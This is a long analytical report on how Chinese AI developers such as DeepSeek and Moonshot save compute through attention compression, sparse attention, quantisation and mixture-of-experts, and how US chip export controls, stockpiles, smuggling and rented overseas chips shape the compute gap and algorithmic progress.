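DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the KV cache, which stores keys and values for earlier tokens. Ordinary attention has many heads, each comparing tokens in its own way, and it stores separate keys and values for each head or group of heads. Latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and all the heads share it. The model learns during training how to compress the keys and values into that list.

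For each token, V3 stores 576 numbers per layer in this way, or 70 KB across all its layers. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 327 KB for Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, both of which already share keys and values among groups of heads. A conversation of 128K tokens therefore takes up 9 GB in V3, 43 GB in Qwen and 68 GB in Llama.

The method requires about four times as many operations per stored token, because each head now works with a list of 576 numbers instead of a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Whether the method speeds up decode depends on the chip. The next table gives the minimum time that attention alone would take for each new token in a 128K conversation, at peak 16-bit speed. The ordinary design has the same 61 layers and 128 heads as V3, with eight sets of keys and values.

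| Chip | Ordinary attention (ms) | Latent attention (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 8.2 | 15 |

Latent attention speeds up the H100, which has spare arithmetic capacity, by reducing how much it reads from memory. It nearly doubles the time the H20 takes, because that chip has plenty of memory bandwidth but little arithmetic capacity. The smaller cache still leaves room for more users on an H20.

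Developers can cut some of the arithmetic by using fewer attention heads. Moonshot gave its Kimi K2 model 64 heads, half as many as V3. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, using 128 heads instead would have added 83 per cent to the operations needed at 128K tokens and reduced the training loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent.

### Sparse attention saves work in long conversations

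With ordinary attention, the work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. Sparse attention uses only the parts that seem relevant. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small network called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the full attention calculation then covers only the highest-scoring tokens.

V4 also compresses its context. In about half of its layers, it merges every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer picks the most relevant entries (1,024 of them in V4-Pro). In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Every layer also uses the last 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the details of the most recent text. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that V3.2 does and 10 per cent of the cache, although it uses more weights per token.

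The sparse design does not seem to have reduced quality. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the V4-Pro base model scored 51.5, compared with 40.2 for the V3.2 base model. But V4-Pro is also larger and has newer training data, which could hide a small loss from the sparse design.

The indexer needs a lot of computation in long conversations because it must still score every entry. V4.1-Flash reduces this computation by having one indexer search the whole conversation and select at most 16,384 positions. Later indexers in the second half of the model search only those. As a result, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases the operations per generated token by only a quarter.

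V4.1-Flash also shrinks the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of the size in DeepSeek's first model. Only four of its 40 layers create a long-term cache, and most of the others reuse one of those four caches. Most of the prompt passes through only the first half of the layers, which halves the arithmetic of prefill, the stage the H20 handles worst.

These savings came with an increase in weights, from 284 billion in V4-Flash to 552 billion in V4.1-Flash, not counting the latter's lookup tables. At 4 bits each, the extra weights take up about 134 GB. A system would have to hold about 50 million tokens of conversation at once, or roughly 360 typical coding-agent sessions, before the smaller cache saved that much memory. Large services easily reach that number, but a company with a single server may not.

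In 69 of its 93 layers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. The other 24 layers use latent attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* cites Moonshot's figure of up to 6.3 times faster decoding with a million tokens of context. But software for reusing an earlier request's cache requires one entry per token, so Moonshot had to write a new version.

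### Quantisation saves memory and bandwidth

V4 and Kimi K3 both quantise their experts, storing the weights in a shorter number format called MXFP4. It uses 4 bits per weight, plus an 8-bit scale factor shared by each group of 32 weights. This averages 4.25 bits per weight, 3.8 times less than a 16-bit format.

Rounding a finished model's weights can harm its accuracy, so both companies start rounding them during the later stages of training. The software keeps a precise copy of each weight but runs the model with a version rounded to 4 bits. It then applies corrections to the precise copy, and the model gradually learns to work well with rounded weights.

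Developers still keep the most sensitive parts in formats with more bits. Kimi K3 does not use 4-bit weights for attention or for the experts that all tokens share. V4.1-Flash stores its long-term cache in 4 bits but keeps the cache for the most recent tokens in 8 bits, because lowering the precision of the recent cache hurts accuracy more.

Unlike the other three methods, quantisation is close to its limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 saved a factor of nearly four, and going from 4 bits to 1 would save at most another factor of about four.

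### Which shortage does each method relieve?

| Method | Arithmetic | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Relieves, in training and inference | Worsens, because the system stores every expert | Relieves for a few users, less in large batches | Worsens |
| Latent attention | Worsens in decode | Relieves | Relieves | Relieves slightly when caches move between machines |
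| Sparse attention | Relieves in long conversations | Little effect unless the model also compresses the cache | Relieves in long conversations | Little effect |
| Quantisation | Relieves only on chips with circuits for the format | Relieves | Relieves | Relieves if chips also exchange shorter numbers |

Mixture-of-experts helps training the most, since the large caches that latent attention shrinks exist only when a trained model is running. It suits the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than an H100. It suits Huawei less well because HBM limits how many chips it can make, so Chinese developers have a particular reason to combine mixture-of-experts with low-precision number formats and small caches.

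### An example: DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a million tokens of context

V4-Pro combines all these ideas, and its published settings are detailed enough to calculate the savings. The first two of its 61 layers use heavy compression, and the rest alternate between light and heavy. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 lightly and 20 heavily compressed layers in the smaller V4-Flash. If V4-Pro follows the same order, it has 30 lightly and 31 heavily compressed layers.

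Each cache entry has 512 numbers, of which 448 take one byte each and 64 take two, or 576 bytes in total. A lightly compressed layer stores one entry for every four tokens, plus 64 bytes for the indexer, which comes to 160 bytes per token. A heavily compressed layer stores one entry for every 128 tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token. The whole cache is therefore

30 × 160 + 31 × 4.5 ≈ 4,900 bytes per token

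An ordinary 16-bit cache with eight sets of keys and values would take 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, or 250,000 bytes per token across all layers. V4-Pro's cache is 2 per cent of that size, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own figure.

The table compares V4-Pro with a hypothetical dense 16-bit model that has the same number of weights and layers and uses ordinary attention. Both models serve one user with a million tokens of context.

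| | Ordinary design | V4-Pro | Saving | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights (GB) | 3,200 | 870 | 3.7 times | Quantisation |
| Memory for the cache (GB) | 250 | 4.9 | 51 times | Compressed attention |
| Operations on weights, per token (billions) | 3,200 | 98 | 33 times | Mixture-of-experts |
| Operations in attention, per token (billions) | 4,000 | 197 | 20 times | Sparse and compressed attention |
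| Total operations per token (billions) | 7,200 | 295 | 24 times | |
| Data read from memory, per token (GB) | 3,450 | 38 | 90 times | Mixture-of-experts and quantisation |

Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, which is too little to hold the ordinary model. They can hold V4-Pro with about 250 GB left over, enough for roughly 50 conversations of a million tokens, compared with one if the cache were ordinary.

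The savings depend on the length of the conversation. At 4,000 tokens, ordinary attention would take only about 16 billion operations per token and V4-Pro's takes 11 billion, so nearly all the saving comes from the experts. At a million tokens, the indexer alone accounts for 123 billion of the 197 billion operations in attention.

The 24-fold figure also overstates the gain, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would probably give better answers than V4-Pro. V3's tenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B is a more realistic guide to what a mixture-of-experts design saves at similar quality.

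Reducing the number of weights has a clearer drawback, since a model stores its knowledge in them. V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's weights but scores nearly as well on several reasoning tests. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, its base model scored 30, compared with 55 for V4-Pro's. V4.1-Flash likewise matches leading closed models on standard agent tests, according to DeepSeek, but falls behind the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. A company short of memory can therefore more easily build a small model that reasons well than one with broad knowledge.

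### Do models designed for new chips leave old ones behind?

Developers design models for the chips they expect to use. If leading models come to depend on large groups of closely linked chips or on FP4 circuits, older hardware will run each new model less efficiently than the last.

There is good evidence that some developers now design models for large groups of closely linked chips. DeepSeek limited each V3 token to experts in four servers because its H800s had slow links, and it dropped that limit in V4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on systems of at least 64 closely linked chips. Nvidia's Blackwell racks and Huawei's CloudMatrix meet that recommendation, but the eight-chip servers in which companies usually run H20s and H200s do not. Nvidia lists only Blackwell as supported hardware for its packaged version of Kimi K3.

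Tests of V4-Pro show the same effect. SemiAnalysis calculates in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* that exchanges between experts take 18 times as long outside a rack's fastest network as inside it. In coding-agent sessions at 96 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured about 103,000 input and output tokens a second per chip in a 72-chip GB300 rack, and 42,000 on B200s. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, and the GB300 is only 1.5 times as fast in FP4, so much of the 2.4-fold gap must come from its larger memory and network.

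FP4 seems to put older chips at much less of a disadvantage. A Hopper chip can expand V4's 4-bit experts to FP8 without losing information, because FP8 covers a wider range of values. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply FP4 weights by FP8 values no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, so a Hopper chip loses nothing on the experts relative to its FP8 speed. It does lose speed on the indexer, which uses FP4 throughout. If the rest of attention runs in 16 bits, running the indexer in FP8 would add about 20 per cent to the arithmetic time at a million tokens, and almost nothing in short conversations.

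Chinese developers have also chosen number formats that run on many chips. DeepSeek used MXFP4 for V4.1-Flash's indexer to support as many kinds of hardware as possible, although other formats were more accurate in its experiments. Moonshot gives the same reason for using MXFP4 in Kimi K3. For the long-term cache, DeepSeek chose a more accurate format, which needs no special circuits because the chip expands it before doing any arithmetic. These companies evidently accept a small loss of accuracy to avoid depending on one generation of Nvidia chips.

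V4 ran on a wide range of hardware soon after its release. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, announced support for Hopper, Blackwell and AMD chips, and for neural processing units, which include Ascend. Huawei said within hours of the release that its whole line of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to running V4, according to the South China Morning Post. This shows that V4 runs on Ascend, but not how fast. DeepSeek also tested its method for overlapping expert traffic with arithmetic on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and found speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use.

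Running such models well on old chips takes more work. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes separate H20 configurations for different workloads. A server with eight 96 GB H20s cannot hold V4-Pro's weights, so an operator needs at least two servers.

New circuits are not always usable right away either. AMD's MI355X supports FP4, but on release day SemiAnalysis could not run V4-Pro on it in the original mix of FP4 and FP8 and had to use an all-FP8 version. Most setups for Nvidia's newer chips worked immediately. Engineers can fix AMD's problem because it lay in the software, but the owner of an eight-chip server cannot turn that server into a 72-chip rack.

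Chipmakers also adapt to the models. Huawei's 950DT, unlike the 910C, supports FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4, according to TrendForce. V4 and Kimi K3 store and process their experts in these formats, so Chinese models and chips are becoming more compatible.

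## Do efficiency gains close the gap if the leader can use them too?

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the designs that let them do more with fewer chips, so American companies can use the same designs on better chips. If a method cuts the operations needed to train a model by 90%, a restricted developer can train that model sooner. But a company with 16 times the computing power can use the same method, and then use the operations it saves to train a better model.

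### Reaching a level sooner and going further

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these two effects. They treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

performance = f(operations), where operations = h(spending)

The function h describes how many operations a dollar buys, and f describes how good a model those operations produce. Chipmakers improve h and researchers improve f, so the same spending yields a better model each year.

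Better chips and methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and increase the performance that a given budget can achieve (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Every developer who can use the better chips and methods benefits from both effects.

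Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers that have large, medium and small budgets. At first none of them can train a model with a particular new capability. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget gets there first, then the medium one, then the smallest. By then the largest has moved on to capabilities the others lack, so the lead can persist even after a capability has spread to everyone.

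Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, and the model still outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests, which is an example of the access effect. Whether the gap had closed also depends on what Meta could have trained on its own chips with Tencent's methods.

The example of the three developers holds each budget constant, but in practice the largest investors have raised theirs fastest. Pilz and colleagues put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite reports that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million three years later.

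### When a gain cancels out

Researchers often combine hardware and methods in one number, effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The gap between a leader and a follower is then

gap = (leader's operations × leader's efficiency) / (follower's operations × follower's efficiency)

If a new method makes both sides ten times as efficient, the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes only when one side cannot use a gain. The table starts with a 16-fold gap in operations and both sides using equally efficient methods.

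| Change | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt a published method | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| The follower keeps a method secret | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| A method makes up for a weakness of the follower's chips | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| A method needs circuits that only the leader's chips have | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| The leader keeps a method secret | 3 | 1 | 48 |

Some of the Chinese work on efficiency narrows the gap. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule nearly doubled training speed on the H800 because that chip's links are slow, and it helps less on chips with fast links. The Pangu team's 1.6-fold gain on Ascend chips also narrowed the gap, since Nvidia's customers could already use well-tuned software. Other methods help the leader more. FP4 arithmetic speeds up Blackwell but not Hopper, and latent attention makes long conversations faster on an H100 but slower on an H20.

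Secrecy mostly favours the leader. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods reach other companies through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs, but in the meantime American companies can read DeepSeek's reports.

A delay in copying the leader's methods affects the gap in the same way as a fixed lag in chips. If the methods take a year to spread, the gap is wider by one year's algorithmic progress, and that extra amount stays constant as long as progress is steady.

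### Turning a ratio into months

A 16-fold gap is hard to picture, but it converts easily into time. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows G-fold each year. L years ago it was Gᴸ times smaller than it is today. A follower whose effective compute is R times smaller than the leader's is therefore where the leader was when Gᴸ = R, which gives

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of 2.83 a year. Together, these increase effective computing power about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold gap equals about 13 months of growth (ln 16 / ln 12 = 2.77 / 2.48 = 1.12 years).

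The next table gives the lag in months for other gaps and growth rates.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | 4-fold gap | 16-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold (more computing power, no better algorithms) | 12 | 24 | 39 |
| 12-fold | 7 | 13 | 22 |
| 25-fold | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| 144-fold (twice the pace of 12-fold growth) | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Faster progress shortens the lag in every column, although the ratio stays the same. If effective compute grew 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute would be seven months behind instead of 13. But the leader would achieve as much in those seven months as it used to in 13, so a shorter lag is weak evidence that a restriction has failed.

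The lag grows with the logarithm of the gap, so large differences in hardware cause fairly modest delays. If the leader's methods take a year to spread, a 16-fold gap becomes a 45-fold one at the 2.83-fold annual rate, but the lag rises only from 13 months to 18.

The formula also shows what a frozen chip limit costs in time. If the follower's effective compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the lag increases each year by

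1 − ln(follower's growth) / ln(leader's growth)

A developer that adds chips at the leader's pace but never gets better ones misses the 1.6-fold yearly gain from faster chips, so its effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 12-fold. It falls a little over two months further behind each year, or nine months after four years. A developer whose total computing power stays constant falls about seven months further behind each year, because its only gains come from better algorithms. A country is therefore in a much better position if it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

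### How fast do algorithms improve?

These lags depend on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They also compared models within families of Meta's Llama, which share a training recipe but differ in size. Within a family, extra capability comes from extra computing power, so the comparison shows how much capability each doubling of computing power adds. Any improvement in the best models over time that computing power doesn't explain must come from better algorithms and data.

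Their central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or ninefold if they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. With computing power growing 4.1-fold a year, the sixfold rate means effective computing power grows about 25-fold a year, so a 16-fold gap is a lag of ten months.

Estimates of efficiency gains run from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending mainly on which Llama family is used to estimate the value of computing power. The first two families give central estimates of fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, a figure that Ho and colleagues distrust. Efficiency gains could take anywhere from six months to two years to make up a 16-fold gap.

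Averaged across the three families, a 16-fold gap in computing power corresponds to 0.47 points of capability on the same scale. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 points apart.

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of computing power at every scale, and they say they lack the data to test this. If large developers save a larger proportion than small ones, a published method can favour the leader even though both sides use it.

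### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For each invention, they measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the invention reduces the computation needed to reach the same result.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, replacing parts of a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measuring how much worse it got. They swapped in older versions of components such as the method of encoding word order, the step that keeps intermediate values in a steady range, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one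 token at a time, they came to 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

Inventions that the team did not test, such as mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, add less than another factor of ten, according to published estimates. Together, the tested and untested inventions account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, out of a total of 22,000-fold.

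The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes to see how fast each improves with computing power. The part of the prediction error that a better model could remove follows a power law:

avoidable error = constant × operations^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. Ten times as many operations therefore cut the avoidable error by 14 per cent with an LSTM and 19 per cent with a Transformer. Removing the Transformer's newer components lowered the exponent only slightly, to 0.089.

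Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold reduction from switching to an early Transformer.

Another change also matters more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text, but it favoured larger models too strongly. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule, which increases both in equal proportion. At 2023 budgets, the correction improves efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

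Multiplied together, the individual efficiency gains come to about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

Suppose a leader has 16 times as much computing power as a follower. The follower's avoidable error is 20 per cent higher than the leader's when both train LSTMs, and 29 per cent higher after both switch to Transformers. The switch widens the performance gap even though the new design is free to everyone and the ratio of computing power is unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones. They estimate that with only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over a similar period.

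That comparison fits a university better than a large Chinese company. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, several hundred times the amount at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold gain. DeepSeek has therefore had nearly the full benefit of both changes, which were public long before V4. The finding is relevant to the future of the chip controls only if researchers find more inventions of this kind.

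The result also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger, so small errors in the slopes have a large effect. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The study stops in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length, and that training may scale differently again.

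If the pattern holds, a developer with constant computing power loses more than the estimated seven months a year, because part of the 2.83-fold yearly gain in algorithms would come from growing budgets, and the developer would miss that part.

### Do diminishing returns let followers catch up?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026), by contrast, expect "meek" models, trained with modest resources, to approach the performance of the best models, because each additional dollar spent on computing power improves a model less than the one before.

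The power law supports part of this. With a constant 16-fold gap, a follower's avoidable error stays 29 per cent above the leader's, but the absolute difference shrinks as both improve, and their predictions become almost equally good.

Models with nearly equal prediction error can have very different abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that, on the company's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a prediction error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. That difference of 0.08 separated a model that could converse fluently from one that could usefully reason step by step. At about 0.76, a model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

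On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, too, a follower whose computing power stays a constant fraction of the leader's does not catch up, because multiplying computing power by 16 adds the same number of points for a weak model as for a strong one.

The gap is more likely to close on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and the leaders had nothing more to gain. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a slightly better model can earn its user most of the reward. A restricted country might therefore match the leader in routine uses of AI and still be at a disadvantage in such contests.

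### Does a shortage of chips slow discovery?

So far the follower has received new methods from elsewhere or found them as easily as the leader. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a restriction could also reduce how many methods a country discovers itself.

For past inventions, the effect would have been small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how many operations the original experiments used and how fast the hardware was. The team that invented the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight 2016-generation Nvidia chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, but some of these still required many chips to test. Researchers developed ZeRO, which divides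 a model's weights and the values used to update them among chips, on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on computing power. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

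His count leaves out some of the computing that research requires. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and they often test an idea only at small scale, leaving others to confirm that it works in large models. The list also omits closed models such as OpenAI's. But researchers with few chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less computing, so the count may overstate how much a cap would block.

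Scale-dependent innovations are the hardest to find with few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at every scale from those that help mainly with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the same distinction and reports that some scale-dependent innovations brought minimal benefit, or even hurt performance, when tested. A team that can run only small tests may discard an idea that would have worked in a large model.

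Research also needs more computing power each year. Barnett found that the operations used to develop a typical innovation grow 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that need almost none. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies can find 1,000 H100-equivalents, since Huawei alone should produce about 880,000 in 2026. The operations are harder to supply, because ten projects of that size would use as much computing power as training V4-Pro, and a company would also use computing power on ideas that fail. A chip shortage would therefore limit how many ideas a country can test long before it made any single test impossible.

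### AI agents as researchers

Barnett's innovations date from a time when people did nearly all the research. In 2026, AI agents took over a growing share of it, and they run on the same chips as other AI work.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

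The estimate is rough. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which also notes that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. The result falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

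In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because real research is messier than benchmark tasks. According to OpenAI internal data he cites, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had predicted.

The Free Press Journal reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Prediction error also misses much of the progress in AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because most progress between the two came from later stages of training.

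How much of the speed-up comes from the chips that run experiments? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. He uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

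Under this formula, a company can double its pace by using 3.5 times as much labour with the same chips, or by doubling both. After allowing for extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Either explanation is bad for a restricted developer. If it had as much research labour as the leader but a sixteenth of the computing power for experiments, the same formula implies that its software would improve at 29 per cent of the leader's pace. If AI agents did all the research and it could run only a sixteenth as many of them, its labour would also be a sixteenth of the leader's, and its pace would drop to 6 per cent of the leader's. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since the exponents are assumptions and a follower can copy methods as well as invent them.

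Copying matters more if the leader's progress speeds up. If the leader's algorithms improve twice as fast as before while the follower's improve at the old pace, the follower falls another six months behind each year. The lag stops growing if the follower can copy the leader's methods after a constant delay, but a one-year delay then leaves it behind by what used to be two years of algorithmic progress.

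Chinese developers also have AI agents and already use them to write Ascend kernels, which few engineers know how to write. No comparable study has measured how much agents speed up research at a Chinese company, or how many of its experiments are delayed by a lack of chips. The evidence that a shortage slows discovery therefore comes from the companies with the most computing power, and it is stronger for the next few years than for the period that Barnett examined.

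## How complete has the loss of access been?

Chinese developers never fully lost access to Nvidia's newest chips. Besides buying the slower chips that the rules allowed, they rented Blackwells in data centres abroad, and some used smuggled ones. Hindustan Times reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth. If those shares are right, China has about 1.8 times the AI computing power it would have if the controls had blocked both routes and nothing had replaced them.

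A strong Chinese model shows what software can do with restricted chips only if it was trained on them. DeepSeek's V3, trained on H800s, and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, trained on H20s, both qualify, though DeepSeek had to overcome only slow links between chips. If a Chinese company used H20s to match an American model trained on B300s, it would have to make up for a 15-fold gap in FP16 speed per chip with better software, more chips or more time. If it rented B300s, it would not face that gap, although it might still have far fewer chips than its rival.

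### Permitted chips and stockpiles

Chinese buyers lost little in the first year of the controls, because they could buy the A800 and H800 until a stricter Bureau of Industry and Security rule took effect in November 2023. They kept the chips they already had, and DeepSeek was still training on H800s in 2024.

The H20, which Nvidia sold next, added much less arithmetic capacity. If all 2.2 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted in China in 2025 had been H20s, they would have equalled about 330,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 2.6 million in memory bandwidth.

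Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which will reduce the effect of any new restriction. Hindustan Times describes a much worse outlook for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, which are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

### H200s that mostly stayed outside China

In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, which could have made legal imports the country's main source of advanced chips. US officials later approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. If all of these were H200s, they would roughly match, in H100 equivalents, all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

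The licences had conditions besides the limit of half of American sales. The Federal Register notice required that production for China not use factory capacity needed for American customers, and that buyers screen their users to keep prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely.

Beijing then did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. It effectively blocked imports of the chip to push companies towards domestic alternatives, Hindustan Times reports, and a large number are said to be sitting in Hong Kong. The government could let them in gradually if the shortage became severe. Until it does, most Chinese companies cannot buy the H200, so the 3.5-fold gap in TPP between it and the B300 reflects only what American rules permit.

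The block may do little to help Huawei. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argued that American sales would add to China's total computing power instead of replacing domestic chips, because Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand. On that view, the block mainly reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers.

Chinese companies still wanted H200s, although the Chinese government kept most of them out of the country. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million of the chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US Bureau of Industry and Security returned all the applications without a decision, which kept the chips out of those data centres too.

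### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its 90 per cent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point directly to nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end. The rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

The documented chips alone equal about a quarter of what China obtained from legal purchases and domestic production, so those two sources must have supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives a total of nearly 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled.

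Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 80,000 B300s, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the entire gap were B300s, it would account for little more than a quarter of the median estimate, and trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

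Epoch AI estimates the smuggled share at a third, while the Institute for Progress estimates it at a fifth. The Institute includes rented chips in its total, but Epoch AI seems to count only chips that China acquired. Without the rented chips, the Institute's estimate would be about 26 per cent. Growing domestic production during 2026 could explain the remaining difference.

Smuggled chips matter most where they are concentrated in clusters. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these fell far short of demand for training.

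### Rented chips

A Chinese company that rents computing power sends its data and programs to a data centre abroad and gets the results back over the network, so the chips never enter China. Since October 2023 the rules had covered chips sold to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but they did not specify whether remote use counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies therefore seemed free to rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

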